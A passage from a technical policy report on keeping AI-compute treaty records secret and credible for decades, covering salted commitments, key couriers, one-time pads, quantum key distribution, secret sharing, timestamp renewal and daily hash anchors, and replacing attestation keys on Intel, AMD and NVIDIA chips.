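| Model weights and training code | 2 to 5 years, longer for dangerous skills |
| Data center layouts | 20 to 30 years |
| Military workloads | 25 to 75 years |
| Inspection methods | As long as inspectors use them |

The ranges are judgments based on this evidence. One log may contain several kinds of record, and the whole file then needs protection for as long as its most sensitive line does. The host should therefore sort the contents into separate files, each with its own key.

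### Why treaty archives are unusually exposed

On 2 December 2026, the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*). Valsorda warned the same day that attackers may be able to read recorded traffic much sooner than anyone had expected if that traffic used the older key exchanges.

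Under the hypothetical treaty, the host gives the inspecting state sealed logs already labeled by chip and date, whereas a spy agency ordinarily has to tap cables, store vast amounts of traffic and guess which parts are worth keeping. The inspecting state keeps the logs even if the treaty collapses and the two states become enemies.

Re-encrypting the host's own copy of the logs does not protect the copies it has handed over. The treaty might require the inspecting state to delete old logs, but nobody could check whether it had kept duplicates.

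### Collecting less

A rival cannot decrypt a record it never received. The treaty could list the few facts that inspectors need, such as the number of operations and the fingerprint of the software, and leave out everything else. Even these facts might reveal a military operation, for example through a sudden rise in chip use at a military site. Daily totals are therefore safer than hourly ones, and totals that arrive a month late are safer still. In the invented data center, which needs about four months to reach the treaty's limit, a month's delay would leave inspectors about three months to react.

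This approach loses evidence, and it assumes that the treaty's drafters requested the right facts. If an informer reports in 2040 that the host cheated in 2031, inspectors will have only those facts.

If a trusted machine examined the full log and released only a verdict, inspectors could learn more without storing more data. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both states verify and that computes on private data without exposing it. For this treaty, this data center could check the log against the rules, report either compliance or a possible violation, and erase the log.

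One such verdict a day for the whole site is only 9,125 bits in 25 years. A corrupted program could still use those bits to leak 35 AES keys, so both states have to check the code. They also have to build and guard the center. If they later find a bug, they cannot recheck old verdicts. The method assumes that the hardware has no hidden way to send data out.

### Commitments and the guessing problem

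The host could instead keep the log at home and hand over a commitment, which is a hash of the log and a random number called a salt. A 64-byte hash cannot contain a one-gigabyte log, so no future computer could recover the log from the hash alone. In a dispute, the host reveals the log and the salt, and the inspecting state hashes them again to check that the result matches the commitment. If the host hashes each part of the log with a separate salt and combines the hashes in a tree, it can reveal one part without the rest.

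This approach makes inspectors depend on the host to produce the log. The treaty would have to count a missing log as a violation, and a host with something worse to hide might accept the penalty. Commitments also keep a value secret only if outsiders cannot guess it.

A case from November 2026 shows how easily that assumption can fail. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, had received an advance briefing on Anthropic's lattice research. He posted a hash of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson recounts on his blog that Michael DeBono then recovered the title by trying every plausible title with the help of two AI models, Gemini and Fable. The title was 16 words long, but much of it was standard technical vocabulary, so it could be guessed without breaking the hash function.

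A declaration of training compute is much easier to guess. Suppose the host declares a figure between 10<sup>20</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations, rounded to three significant digits, in a format that both states know. There are 900 possible figures for each power of ten, or 5,400 in all. The inspecting state can hash each one and look for a match. The next table assumes one graphics card that tests 10 billion guesses a second.

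| What the host hashes | Possibilities | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to three digits | 5,400 | Under a microsecond |
| The same, with a date in a known year and a chip count up to 10,000 | 19.7 billion | 2 seconds |
| The same, with compute to six digits | 19.7 trillion | 33 minutes |
| Compute to three digits, with a 256-bit random salt | 6 × 10<sup>80</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>63</sup> years |

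The salt makes guessing the declaration infeasible, since even a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need about 2<sup>134</sup> steps. Adding detail to the declaration makes guessing only slightly harder.

The host needs a new salt for each declaration, because otherwise opening one would expose all the others to guessing. It also has to trust its random number generator, because a planted weakness like the one in Dual EC DRBG could make the salts predictable.

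Someone with unlimited computing power could still recover the figure, because only one combination of figure and 256-bit salt is likely to match a 512-bit hash. A 1,024-bit salt removes this risk if the hash function behaves like a random one. For each of the 5,400 figures, about 2<sup>512</sup> salts would then produce the same hash, so the hash would give no useful clue to the right figure. The longer salt needs 96 more bytes of storage.

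### Keys sent by algorithm or by courier

Some inspecting states will insist on holding the log itself because they don't trust the host to keep it. The host then has to encrypt it, and a hybrid key exchange is the easiest way to protect the AES key. The recommended pair, FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, adds little overhead, but AES-256 and at least one of the two have to remain secure for as long as the log is sensitive.

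Schneier was surprised that the NSA pushed so hard for post-quantum algorithms, because they are newer and less studied and so may be more vulnerable to AI. This concern applies less to Classic McEliece, which is much older, but it is a good reason to avoid using public-key encryption for the secrets that must be kept longest.

Encryption also leaves the length of a file visible. The host should pad every log to the same size, or its rival will see which days were busy.

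A courier can replace the key exchange. The host generates an AES key for each log and has a copy delivered by hand to the disputes panel. The inspecting state receives the encrypted logs without any encrypted keys. The treaty would need 91 million keys over 25 years, which would take up 2.9 GB and fit on a memory stick. Secrecy would then depend on nobody breaking AES-256 or copying the memory stick.

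Governments disagree about whether to rely on keys shared in advance. The *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution*, from four European security agencies (ANSSI, BSI, NLNCSA and the Swedish National Communications Security Authority), accepts them where secure delivery is practical. *Preparing for Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, a November 2025 memo from the US Department of War, orders the military to stop relying on them for quantum resistance by the end of 2030. It exempts keys that the NSA supplies for Type 1 devices, the equipment it certifies for classified information.

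The exception suggests that the Pentagon objects mainly to how others supply and manage such keys. Delivering them to a vast number of military devices is a serious problem, but the treaty needs only one sender and one vault.

A one-time pad also removes the reliance on AES. The pad is a random key as long as the message, and the host combines the two piece by piece. For example, the host adds a message digit of 8 to a pad digit of 5 to get 13, and records only the 3. Someone who sees the 3 learns nothing about the message digit, because any digit could have produced it with a suitable pad digit. This protection is called information-theoretic because it holds against unlimited computing power.

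A one-time pad has to be random, secret and used only once. Soviet officials used these pads for the Venona messages, but their suppliers had printed some pages twice. The duplicates helped American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages.

Pads also take up as much space as the data they encrypt. If each sealed log is 1 GB, the treaty would need 10 TB of pad a day, or about one large hard drive every three days. After 25 years the total would be about 91,000 TB, which would cost $4.6 million at $50 per terabyte. A government could afford that, but it would be simpler to use pads only for the military logs.

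### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) creates shared keys by sending particles of light. In BB84, the most common version, the sender puts a random bit on each particle using one of two encodings, and the receiver guesses which one was used. They then openly compare encodings and keep the bits for which the receiver guessed correctly.

An eavesdropper also has to guess each particle's encoding, and measuring a particle in the wrong encoding disturbs it. An eavesdropper who intercepts every particle causes errors in about a quarter of the bits that the parties keep. If the parties compare 100 of those bits, the eavesdropper has about one chance in three trillion of going unnoticed.

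QKD is attractive for long-lived secrets because its security does not depend on a hard mathematical problem. A rival who recorded the exchange could not use a later breakthrough in mathematics to recover the key. The parties still have to authenticate each other, but the authentication only has to be secure during the exchange. A key exchanged in 2031 stays secret even if the signature scheme used for authentication is broken in 2040. The Quantum Communications Hub, a British research program, has urged businesses with long-term secrets to begin deploying QKD alongside quantum-resistant algorithms.

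Others in the field are more cautious. DSIT's *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), which the British government commissioned, draws on 38 interviews. Most interviewees expected QKD to become an extra layer of protection but were not convinced that anyone needs it to protect against quantum computers. The few users outside universities were still running trials. Two thirds of the interviewees were academics or QKD suppliers, so the sample was probably biased toward the technology.

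Western security agencies mostly advise against quantum key distribution (QKD). NCSC's *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025) rules out support for QKD in British government and military systems and advises other users not to rely on it alone. The Department of War forbids the US military even to test QKD for securing communications without special permission. The four European agencies see only niche uses for it and prioritize post-quantum algorithms. France's ANSSI is slightly more open, and its *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* says QKD might add a second layer of defense on a direct link between two points.

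China has been more enthusiastic about QKD. In 2017 it opened a 2,000-kilometer QKD line between Beijing and Shanghai, so a Chinese negotiator might well propose the technology.

Distance is the main practical obstacle. The four European agencies say commercial systems reach about 100 kilometers. Longer lines need relay stations, and each station has access to the key. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometers apart, so a fiber line would need about 110 relays. A satellite could cover the distance, but in most current designs it also has access to the key, and one of the rivals might own the satellite.

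The full theoretical guarantee also requires a one-time pad. The hypothetical archive would use 926 megabits of pad a second, far more than QKD can supply. If the parties used the QKD keys for AES instead, the data would be only as safe as AES. Researchers have also broken several QKD systems by exploiting the physical behavior of their components.

The NCSC stresses that QKD cannot establish who is at the other end of the line, so the parties also need either post-quantum signatures or keys shared in advance. If a courier has to bring the shared keys, the same courier could bring all 2.9 GB of keys for the sealed logs.

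QKD also protects a link against outsiders but not against the state that receives the logs. It could help protect the link between the host and the disputes panel, but a courier can do the same over any distance at much lower cost.

### Splitting records among custodians

A single vault holding the archived records is a tempting target for a spy. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several custodians so that none of them can read it alone.

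Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The host picks a random number, say 4, and computes 7 + 4*x* for *x* = 1, 2 and 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are 0, 4 and 8. The second and third custodians can see that their shares differ by 4, so they go back two steps from 4 to reach −4, which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 11. One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret, because any single share is consistent with every possible secret. The formula 7 + 4*x* describes a straight line, and requiring three custodians instead of two means replacing it with a curve.

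The host could split either the AES keys or the logs among custodians. Splitting the keys is cheap, but the inspecting state still holds the encrypted logs and can try to break AES. If the host splits the logs and gives the inspecting state only commitments, that state has no encrypted logs to attack. Each share is as large as the log, so five custodians would need about 456,000 TB of storage in total, costing about $23 million.

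The host has to deliver the shares by hand. If it sends them over encrypted links, a rival could record the transmissions and decrypt them years later.

The remaining assumption is that the rival won't get enough shares to rebuild a log from custodians who betray or lose them. Suppose any three of five custodians can rebuild a log, and each has an independent 10% chance of letting its shares reach the rival within 25 years. The rival then has a 0.9% chance of getting shares from at least three custodians. At 20% each, the chance is 5.8%. The true risk is probably higher, because custodians may buy the same faulty software or come under pressure from the same great power.

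Custodians can reduce the risk by refreshing their shares. In the small example, they could add 5, 10 and 15 to the three shares, again keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11, which gives 5, 3 and 1. The secret is still 7, but an old share no longer works with a new one, so a thief would have to steal enough shares between two refreshes. Refreshing works only if the custodians erase the old shares.

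One possible arrangement gives one share to each rival state and one to each of three neutral countries. Neither rival could read a log without help from two neutral countries, and the host could not block access on its own. Finding three countries that both the United States and China would trust for 25 years may be harder than the mathematics.

### Destroying keys on a schedule

Once a log is too old to be useful in a dispute, keeping it readable only creates risk. The custodians can make it unreadable by destroying its key.

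Destroying the keys on schedule does not protect the log if the AES key is also stored beside it, encrypted under the disputes panel's public key. A rival who breaks the public-key scheme can recover the AES key without the panel's private key. Scheduled destruction therefore works only if a courier delivered the keys. The encrypted log then stays secret until someone breaks AES, or permanently if the host used a one-time pad.

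No custodian can prove that it kept no copy of the key. Splitting the key among custodians reduces this problem. If five custodians hold one share each and rebuilding the key takes three shares, the key can't be recovered once any three custodians have destroyed every copy of their shares, even if the other two secretly keep theirs.

The hardest part is agreeing on when to destroy the logs. The host will want to destroy military logs first because they stay sensitive for decades, but inspectors may need those most. The treaty could require military logs to be destroyed after two years and the rest after ten, and let the inspecting state delay the destruction of any log in an open dispute. It should also limit these delays, perhaps to 100 logs a year, because otherwise the inspecting state could block all destruction by disputing every log.

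The commitments can stay in the archive after the custodians destroy the keys, because commitments made with long salts reveal almost nothing about the logs. A host that kept its own copy of a log and its salt could still open the commitment years later to answer a false accusation.

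## Keeping old signed records credible

The archive's signed records also have to stay credible as evidence for decades.

Suppose two states have signed a treaty, and in 2029 the host state declares that its data center holds 10,000 AI chips. It signs the declaration with a key on the elliptic curve P-384. In 2038, researchers publish a practical attack on P-384. In 2040, inspectors find purchase records for 16,000 chips, all delivered before the declaration. The host replies that it never made the declaration and that the inspecting state must have forged it. This defense would be strong, because by then anyone able to break P-384 could forge and backdate the declaration. Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, calls the general threat "harvest now, forge later".

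To reject the defense, a tribunal would need proof that the declaration and its signature existed in their current form before anyone could forge them. Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann explain in *On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems* that a proven date is enough. If the file existed in its current form on a certain day, nobody has changed it since. If it also carried a valid signature at a time when only the host could sign, the host can't disown it.

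The usual proof is a timestamp, which is third-party evidence that the file existed by a certain time. A timestamp doesn't show when the host signed. *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme* (Mets and Parsovs, 2019) found that Estonia's signatures do not in practice establish the time of signing, although the law requires it. The tribunal doesn't need the exact time, as long as the latest possible signing date falls before the break date.

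### How timestamp renewal works

To make an ordinary timestamp, a dating service adds the current time to a file's hash and signs both. That signature can fail just as the host's did. According to *Long-Term Secure Time-Stamping using Preimage-Aware Hash Functions* (Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann, 2017), Bayer and colleagues proposed in 1993 that the document and the old signature be timestamped again while the signature is still sound. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) made timestamp renewal an internet standard.

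An archive that follows the standard hashes each record together with its signature and builds a hash tree from the results, as LMS does with its keys. With 10,000 chip reports and one declaration, the tree has 14 levels. Changing any record would change the root, the value at the top of the tree, so one timestamp on the root dates all the records. To prove later that the declaration was in the tree, the archive needs only 14 other hashes, or 896 bytes.

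If a timestamping service signs with ML-DSA and mathematicians start to make progress on the lattice problems behind it, the archive can send a hash of the old timestamp to a second service, which dates the hash and signs it with a different scheme. The archive doesn't have to open any records to do this. If someone breaks ML-DSA a year later, the new timestamp still shows that the old one existed when only the first service could have made it.

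If the hash function weakens, someone might construct a false declaration that fits the old tree, so re-dating is not enough. The archive has to rehash every record and all the earlier timestamps with a new function, then have the new root dated. Gondrom and colleagues call this hash-tree renewal. A machine that hashes one gigabyte per second could process 25 years of signed reports, about 3 TB, in under an hour. The 91,000 TB of sealed logs would take 100 such machines 11 days.

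| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The host signs | Nobody else can forge its signature yet |
| The archive builds the tree | Nobody can find a second record that fits the same root |
| A service dates the root | The service is honest about the time, and nobody can forge its signature before the next renewal |
| A new service dates the old timestamp | The old signature scheme is still secure that day, and the tree's hash function stays secure afterward |
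| The archive rehashes everything | The old hash function is still secure that day, and the archive still has every record |
| The tribunal checks the chain | The newest timestamp is secure on the day of the check |

The tribunal also has to confirm that the host's certificate was valid in 2029, though its issuer may have closed long ago. Long-term signature formats such as XAdES store the certificates and proof of their status in the signed file. According to Open-EID's *libdigidocpp 4.3.0*, the documentation for Estonia's signing software, a checker who trusts the issuers then needs no outside information.

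Sealed logs and commitments need extra care. The timestamp on a sealed log covers the exact bits of the encrypted file, so an archive that re-encrypts the log loses the proof of its date. Gondrom and colleagues also warn that someone may be able to pick a decryption key that produces a different text. The host should therefore also hand over a salted hash of the unencrypted log.

With a commitment, the inspecting state holds only a hash, so it can't rehash the log with a new function. The ANSI and ISO standards are ambiguous about this kind of renewal, according to *Analysis of Client-side Security for Long-term Time-stamping Services* (2021). One solution is for the host to commit to the same log again with a new hash function while the old one is still secure. In a dispute, the host would have to produce one log that matches both commitments.

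A hash function can fail in some ways without ruining the timestamps that rely on it. Buldas and Laur (2006), in *Do Broken Hash Functions Affect the Security of Time-Stamping Schemes?*, show that finding one collision does not let a forger backdate documents at will. If an inventor prepares two files with the same hash and has one timestamped, the timestamp is also correct for the other, because both files existed that day.

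Under a treaty, a host could prepare two declarations with the same hash, one for 10,000 chips and one for 16,000, and hand over the first. In 2040 it could produce the second and accuse the inspectors of switching them. The inspecting state can prevent this by putting a fresh random number in front of each declaration before hashing it for the tree, because the host can't prepare a collision for a number it doesn't know.

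### Anchoring every day

An archive can renew its timestamps before an algorithm fails only if it knows when that will happen. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found "have always existed", so an archive that waited for the public warning of December 2026 might have renewed too late.

Gondrom and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2007 and advised archives to keep at least two sets of evidence for each record, each set using a different hash function and a dating service with a different signature scheme.

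A treaty can also make the dates independent of signatures. Every evening, starting on the first day, the archive would send the day's root to both states and to three neutral countries, and each would store this root, called an anchor, with the date. A rival that breaks P-384 in 2033, openly or in secret, could not then add a forged record to any earlier day. With yearly anchors, a break in December would cast doubt on almost a full year of records.

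Each day's tree should also include the previous day's root, so that the latest root covers the whole archive. Newspapers in several countries could then print one root a month, which would leave copies in libraries that a hacker can't alter. In 1995, the timestamping company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes a similar arrangement in which a service publishes a few values in a write-once medium to convince people who don't trust it. The states could also put the roots in a public blockchain. Meng and Chen (2022), in *A Blockchain-based Long-term Time-Stamping Scheme*, point out that this removes the need for a trusted timestamping service, but that the blockchain's algorithms are also secure for only a limited time.

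The anchors take up almost no space. One 64-byte root a day for 25 years makes 9,125 roots, or 584 kilobytes. A second root each day, made with a different hash function, brings the total to about 1.2 megabytes. At 50 roots a page, the first set would fill a 183-page book.

Long-lived archives lose some security. Buldas and colleagues found that the security of one hash-based renewal scheme falls with the cube of time. After 25 years, it would be lower than after one year by a factor of 15,625, or about 14 bits. That loss is easily tolerable with a 512-bit hash.

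The host should also receive the full list of hashes each day and have 30 days to object to any record in its name that it doesn't recognize. Without this check, an inspecting state that had secretly broken P-384 by 2029 could add 50 forged declarations to that day's tree and reveal the most useful one in 2040.

### The 2029 declaration before the tribunal

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2029 | The host signs the declaration, and the inspecting state checks the signature and saves the certificates. That evening the archive builds the tree with SHA-512, a service dates the root using ML-DSA, and both states and the three neutral countries store it. |
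| 1 April 2029 | Newspapers print the latest root. |
| 13 April 2029 | The host's time to object runs out. |
| June 2034 | Attacks on lattices improve. A second service dates the old timestamp, using SLH-DSA with SHA-3. |
| December 2037 | After researchers find weaknesses in SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-512, the archive finishes rehashing everything with SHA-3, and a service dates the new root. |
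| 2038 | Researchers publish the attack on P-384. |
| 2040 | The host disowns the declaration. |

The tribunal checks the timestamps from newest to oldest. It hashes the declaration with SHA-3, follows the path up to the 2037 root, and checks that the timestamp on that root is still secure. The same tree contains the 2029 and 2034 timestamps, so both existed before SHA-512 failed. The 2034 timestamp covers the 2029 one, which therefore existed before anyone could forge ML-DSA signatures.

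The tribunal then hashes the declaration with SHA-512 and compares the resulting 2029 root with the neutral countries' copies. It can also follow the daily roots forward to the one that newspapers printed on 1 April. Finally, it checks the P-384 signature against the saved certificates.

To maintain its defense, the host would have to claim that someone forged the declaration by 14 March 2029, nine years before the public attack, and that its own officials missed the forgery for 30 days. A tribunal could reasonably reject this claim.

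### A late renewal and a corrupt custodian

Suppose the archive had relied on signed timestamps alone, and the inspecting state had secretly broken both P-384 and ML-DSA in 2033. It could forge a declaration and a matching timestamp from March 2029, then insert both into the archive. The renewal in June 2034 would cover the forgery along with the genuine records, and every later check would succeed. Once the break became known, the tribunal could not tell which declarations were real. Anchors would expose the forgery, because it would not match the root that other countries had stored in 2029.

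Anchors don't help if the rehashing happens too late. A forger who had fully broken SHA-512 before December 2037 could build a false declaration that matches the genuine root, even if that root had been printed in a newspaper. Only the second daily root, made with a different hash function, would expose the forgery.

Custodians can also be dishonest. Suppose the treaty had appointed only one neutral custodian, and the inspecting state bribed it in March 2039. Together they could rebuild the tree for 14 March 2029 to include a false declaration, then recompute the roughly 3,650 later roots in seconds. The host's copies would not match, but the tribunal might not believe the host.

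With three neutral countries, the tribunal could accept any root that at least two of them hold. If each has an independent 10% chance of colluding with the forger, the forger has a 2.8% chance of getting at least two. Requiring all three to agree would reduce this to 0.1%, but a single corrupt custodian could then discredit a genuine record, and there is a 27% chance that at least one is corrupt. The majority rule is better, and the newspapers provide a further check.

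### Experience and costs

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. McPherrin (2025) recounts in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that before the system began in 2013, an issuer could make a false certificate for a small attack without anyone noticing. Issuers now submit certificates to public logs built as hash trees, and browsers generally reject a certificate without proof that a log accepted it. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, much as the host would watch for declarations it never made.

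The nonprofit Let's Encrypt spent nearly seven figures a year on cloud services for its early logs, according to Aas (2025) in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. Each of its log databases held six months of certificates and took up 7 to 10 TB. Some important logs also failed to add new certificates within the promised time, usually 24 hours.

A newer design stores the tree as ordinary files. Valsorda reports in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* running such a log on one server for $10,000 a year. The log held 314 GiB in June 2026. The busiest six-month log so far has had 1.93 billion entries, about 21 times the 91 million chip reports that the hypothetical data center would send in 25 years. At $10,000 a year each, three neutral countries could each keep a full log of hashes for 25 years for about $750,000 in total.

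Finding independent operators has been harder than paying for the servers. Five organizations run the logs that hold most of the world's certificates, according to Feisty Duck. Valsorda warns that restoring a log from a backup would erase entries its operator had already promised to keep, so a custodian must not lose data in the first place. These logs are not yet proven to preserve evidence for decades, because operators can delete old sections soon after the certificates in them expire.

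For longer periods, most of the figures for computing time and storage come from simulations. In *ELSA*, Geihs and Buchmann (2018) simulated storing 12,000 small files for 100 years. Renewing a separate timestamp for every file took almost 22 minutes, while renewing one timestamp for a tree of all the files took 0.34 seconds. The evidence took up 1.75 GB with separate timestamps and 17 MB with the tree.

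Estonia has had to renew old digital signatures because they relied on SHA-1, for which researchers published a collision in February 2017. That June, the country's Information System Authority (RIA) released a program that searched a user's computer for old signed files and added new timestamps to them. RIA planned to support the program for a year but continued until 2020 because people still wanted it. According to RIA's *The new version of the ID card software* (2021), the national software has shown a warning since July 2021 on SHA-1 signatures in the old format unless the file received a new timestamp before 1 July 2018.

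Estonia's renewal of old signatures began after the first public collision. That was probably soon enough, because a collision does not let a forger alter an existing file. But Estonia left the work to individual users, and anyone who missed the deadline now has a doubtful signature. A treaty archive should renew all its records centrally.

Stančić (2018), in *TRUSTER Preservation Model*, studied three institutions that held signed records, including pension, tax and medical records. None had taken any steps to preserve the signatures, and some of the signatures had already expired.

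### Whether the cryptography adds anything

A skeptic could say that neutral witnesses and newspapers make old records credible more than the signatures do, and archivists have some sympathy for this view. Stančić lists removing the signatures as one of three well-known ways to preserve signed records, and suggests that for some purposes an archive could keep a trusted database and dispose of the originals. That works when everyone trusts the archive, but two rival states are unlikely to trust the same one.

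The skeptic is largely right about dates. *MoPS* (2017), a design for long-term archives, lets users date a hash through widely visible media, a signed timestamp or a notary. If enough custodians are honest, the anchors prove the date without signed timestamps. A treaty with a small budget could therefore do without them, but it would still have to rehash the archive and anchor the new root whenever a hash function weakened.

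Hashing lets the witnesses store only 64 bytes a day and learn nothing about the reports' contents. Otherwise they would need copies of all 91 million reports, and each copy could leak. But the witnesses can't show who wrote a record they have never read, so the tribunal still needs the host's signature, made in 2029 when only the host could make it.

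## Moving attestation keys on chips already in service

Renewed timestamps keep old reports credible, but they don't protect new reports signed with a key that a rival can break. Two states that sign a treaty may already own a million chips with such keys. Replacing the chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, so the states will want to put new keys into the old chips. Whether they can do so depends on which parts of the chip cannot be changed after manufacture.

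### From boot code to signed report

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open design for the root of trust inside data center chips. Its specification covers every step from startup to the signed report.

When such a chip powers on, it runs boot code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. The boot code verifies the maker's signature on the firmware, the first software that the maker can replace. It checks the maker's keys against a hash stored in fuses, tiny connections that the factory burns once. According to CHIPS Alliance, this hash covers an elliptic-curve key and either an LMS or an ML-DSA key.

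Other fuses hold a random secret that differs from chip to chip. The chip computes its factory identity key from this secret, and the maker issues a certificate for the key. The chip then makes a further key for each layer of software it loads. In simplified form,

next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next software),

where HMAC is a standard way to hash data together with a secret. Each secret yields a signing key, and the previous key signs the new key's certificate. If anyone changes the firmware, its hash changes too, and the chip ends up with a different key.

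The last key in the series is the attestation key. To request a report, the inspecting state sends a random number, and the chip signs it along with the hashes of its software. The random number stops the host from resending an old report. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, describes much the same exchange for the company's Hopper GPUs.

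An attacker who breaks the attestation key's elliptic curve gets that one private key, but cannot reverse HMAC to recover the fused secret from which the key was derived. The chip can therefore derive a safe key for a new algorithm from the same secret, if the maker writes firmware to do so.

CHIPS Alliance does not try to defend against attackers who open the chip's package, so a treaty chip would still need the tamper-proof enclosure that Ammann and Dalrymple propose.

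### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA use

Intel relies on P-256 throughout. Its SGX technology protects a single program from the rest of the machine, and TDX does the same for a whole virtual machine. Intel's certificate specification uses P-256 for the root, the intermediate certificates and each chip's certificate (Intel, 2020). A small program signed by Intel creates the attestation key, also on P-256, and a key derived from the processor's fuses certifies the attestation key (Intel, 2025). TDX uses the same certificates, and its report format has fields for a P-256 signature.

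AMD uses larger keys. Its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) specifies RSA-4096 for the root and intermediate keys and P-384 for the chip's own key, which signs the reports directly.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists P-384 for every signing component in the GB200 switch tray, which connects the GPUs in a rack. NVIDIA (2025) lists no other signature algorithm for its network parts. Hopper GPUs also sign with P-384, using a key from their fuses.

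| Link | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | P-256, valid to the end of 2049 | RSA-4096, 25 years | P-384 |
| Intermediate certificate | P-256, about 15 years | RSA-4096, 25 years | P-384 |
| Chip certificate | P-256, about 7 years | P-384, 7 years | P-384 |
| Attestation key | P-256, made by software | The chip key itself | P-384 |

Intel's attestation key is the easiest of these to replace, because the company could ship a program that makes an ML-DSA key. The fuse-based key that certifies it is harder to replace. Another Intel program computes that key, so a new version could probably compute a post-quantum one, but Intel would also have to certify each processor's new key. Intel generates the matching public key itself, which suggests that it holds, or once held, secrets from which the private key can be derived. Anyone who obtained those secrets could sign reports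 that appear to come from the chip.

AMD's chip key depends on a fused secret and the firmware's patch level, according to the IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024). AMD issues certificates on request, even for firmware it has not yet released. A post-quantum key would need new firmware, and AMD ties each chip to the public half of its RSA root key. The first stage of the boot process is also fixed. *AMD GPZ Technical Report* (2022), a Google security review, describes it as an unchangeable boot ROM that checks the next program.

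NVIDIA can update its firmware, but it does not allow anyone else's attestation certificates on its external roots of trust, the separate security chips that guard other components (NVIDIA, 2026). A treaty body could not install its own certificates there, although it could keep its own list of the chips' public keys. None of the three companies' documents describes how to give a post-quantum attestation key to a chip already in service.

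### What a weak P-256 would mean

If the suspicion about 256-bit curves is correct, a forger could attack Intel's certificate chain at any level. The register of public keys described earlier would stop the forger from inventing chips and certifying them with a forged root signature, but not from forging reports with a real chip's broken key.

AMD's and NVIDIA's chains do not use the suspect curves, although Valsorda regards P-384 and RSA as no more than stopgaps.

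Most AI servers combine NVIDIA GPUs with an Intel or AMD processor, so a server's attestation is only as secure as the weaker vendor's part of it. Intel offers a combined check of a protected virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs (Intel, 2026). A host that could forge the Intel part of the check could pair genuine GPU reports with a false account of the software that directs the GPUs.

Until Intel replaces P-256, AMD processors are therefore the better choice for treaty servers on cryptographic grounds. However, Intel (2026) reports that AMD disclosed 55 vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025, while Intel disclosed 31. Intel is not a neutral source, since it competes with AMD.

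### Post-quantum hardware so far

Caliptra is the most complete design. In version 2.1, each certificate carries both a P-384 and an ML-DSA-87 signature. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) list ML-DSA and quantum-resistant device identities as features of version 2.0. Google-backed OpenTitan, another open root of trust, can check its boot software with SLH-DSA as well as an elliptic-curve signature. OpenTitan chips entered production in 2025.

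Commercial processors have partly moved to quantum-resistant cryptography. Intel introduced quantum-resistant checks on microcode, the processor's lowest-level software, in PC chips in 2023 and in Xeon 6 server chips in 2024. These checks control what the processor loads, but its attestation keys still use P-256. Intel promises post-quantum algorithms at every level of all new platforms by 2030. WhatPSU's *AMD Unveils 6th Gen EPYC "Venice" Server Processors with Zen 6 Architecture* reports that AMD's forthcoming Venice server processors will support post-quantum algorithms alongside RSA-4096.

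The chips also need a way to send the new signatures. Server components commonly exchange certificates and signed measurements through a protocol called SPDM, and version 1.4 added the post-quantum standards in 2025. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* still specifies version 1.1, even for new parts such as the NVLink6 switch and the ConnectX-9 network adapter.

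Many servers also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys and signs reports about the startup software. Infineon's SLB 9672, introduced in 2022, checks its own firmware updates with XMSS but signs reports with older algorithms. The best measurements of a post-quantum TPM come from a prototype in Vaccaro, Bravi and Lioy's *Integration of Post-Quantum Cryptography in the Keylime Agent for Quantum-Safe Remote Attestation*. The prototype adds ML-DSA-87 to Keylime, an open-source system that repeatedly checks the software on a fleet of machines. No hardware TPM with post-quantum signatures was on sale when the paper came out in April 2026, so the prototype used a software TPM on an emulated ARM board.

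| | RSA-2048 | P-256 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sign a report | 0.72 s | 0.28 s | 0.72 s |
| Time to make an attestation key | 15.97 s | 12.72 s | 11.86 s |
| Signature | 256 bytes | 64 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Private key | 256 bytes | 32 bytes | 4,896 bytes |

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that the new algorithm adds no delay, which is true compared with RSA, but signing takes about 2.6 times as long as with P-256. The difference hardly matters for a chip that reports once an hour, since 0.72 seconds is 0.02% of an hour. Real hardware may behave differently from an emulated board.

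The larger private key could be a problem for small security chips. An IETF draft suggests storing only the short random seed from which the chip can recompute the key. This doesn't work for certificates and trusted public keys, which the chip has to store in full.

### Three kinds of chip

Before planning a migration, the two states should test each model of chip and sort it by what its owner can still change.

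A fully updatable chip has boot code that already checks a post-quantum signature, as in Caliptra 2.1. A Xeon 6 might also qualify if Intel writes the necessary programs. The host installs firmware that supports the new attestation algorithm, the chip makes a new key, and the inspecting state registers that key. The chip should then raise its minimum firmware version so that the host can't reinstall the old firmware.

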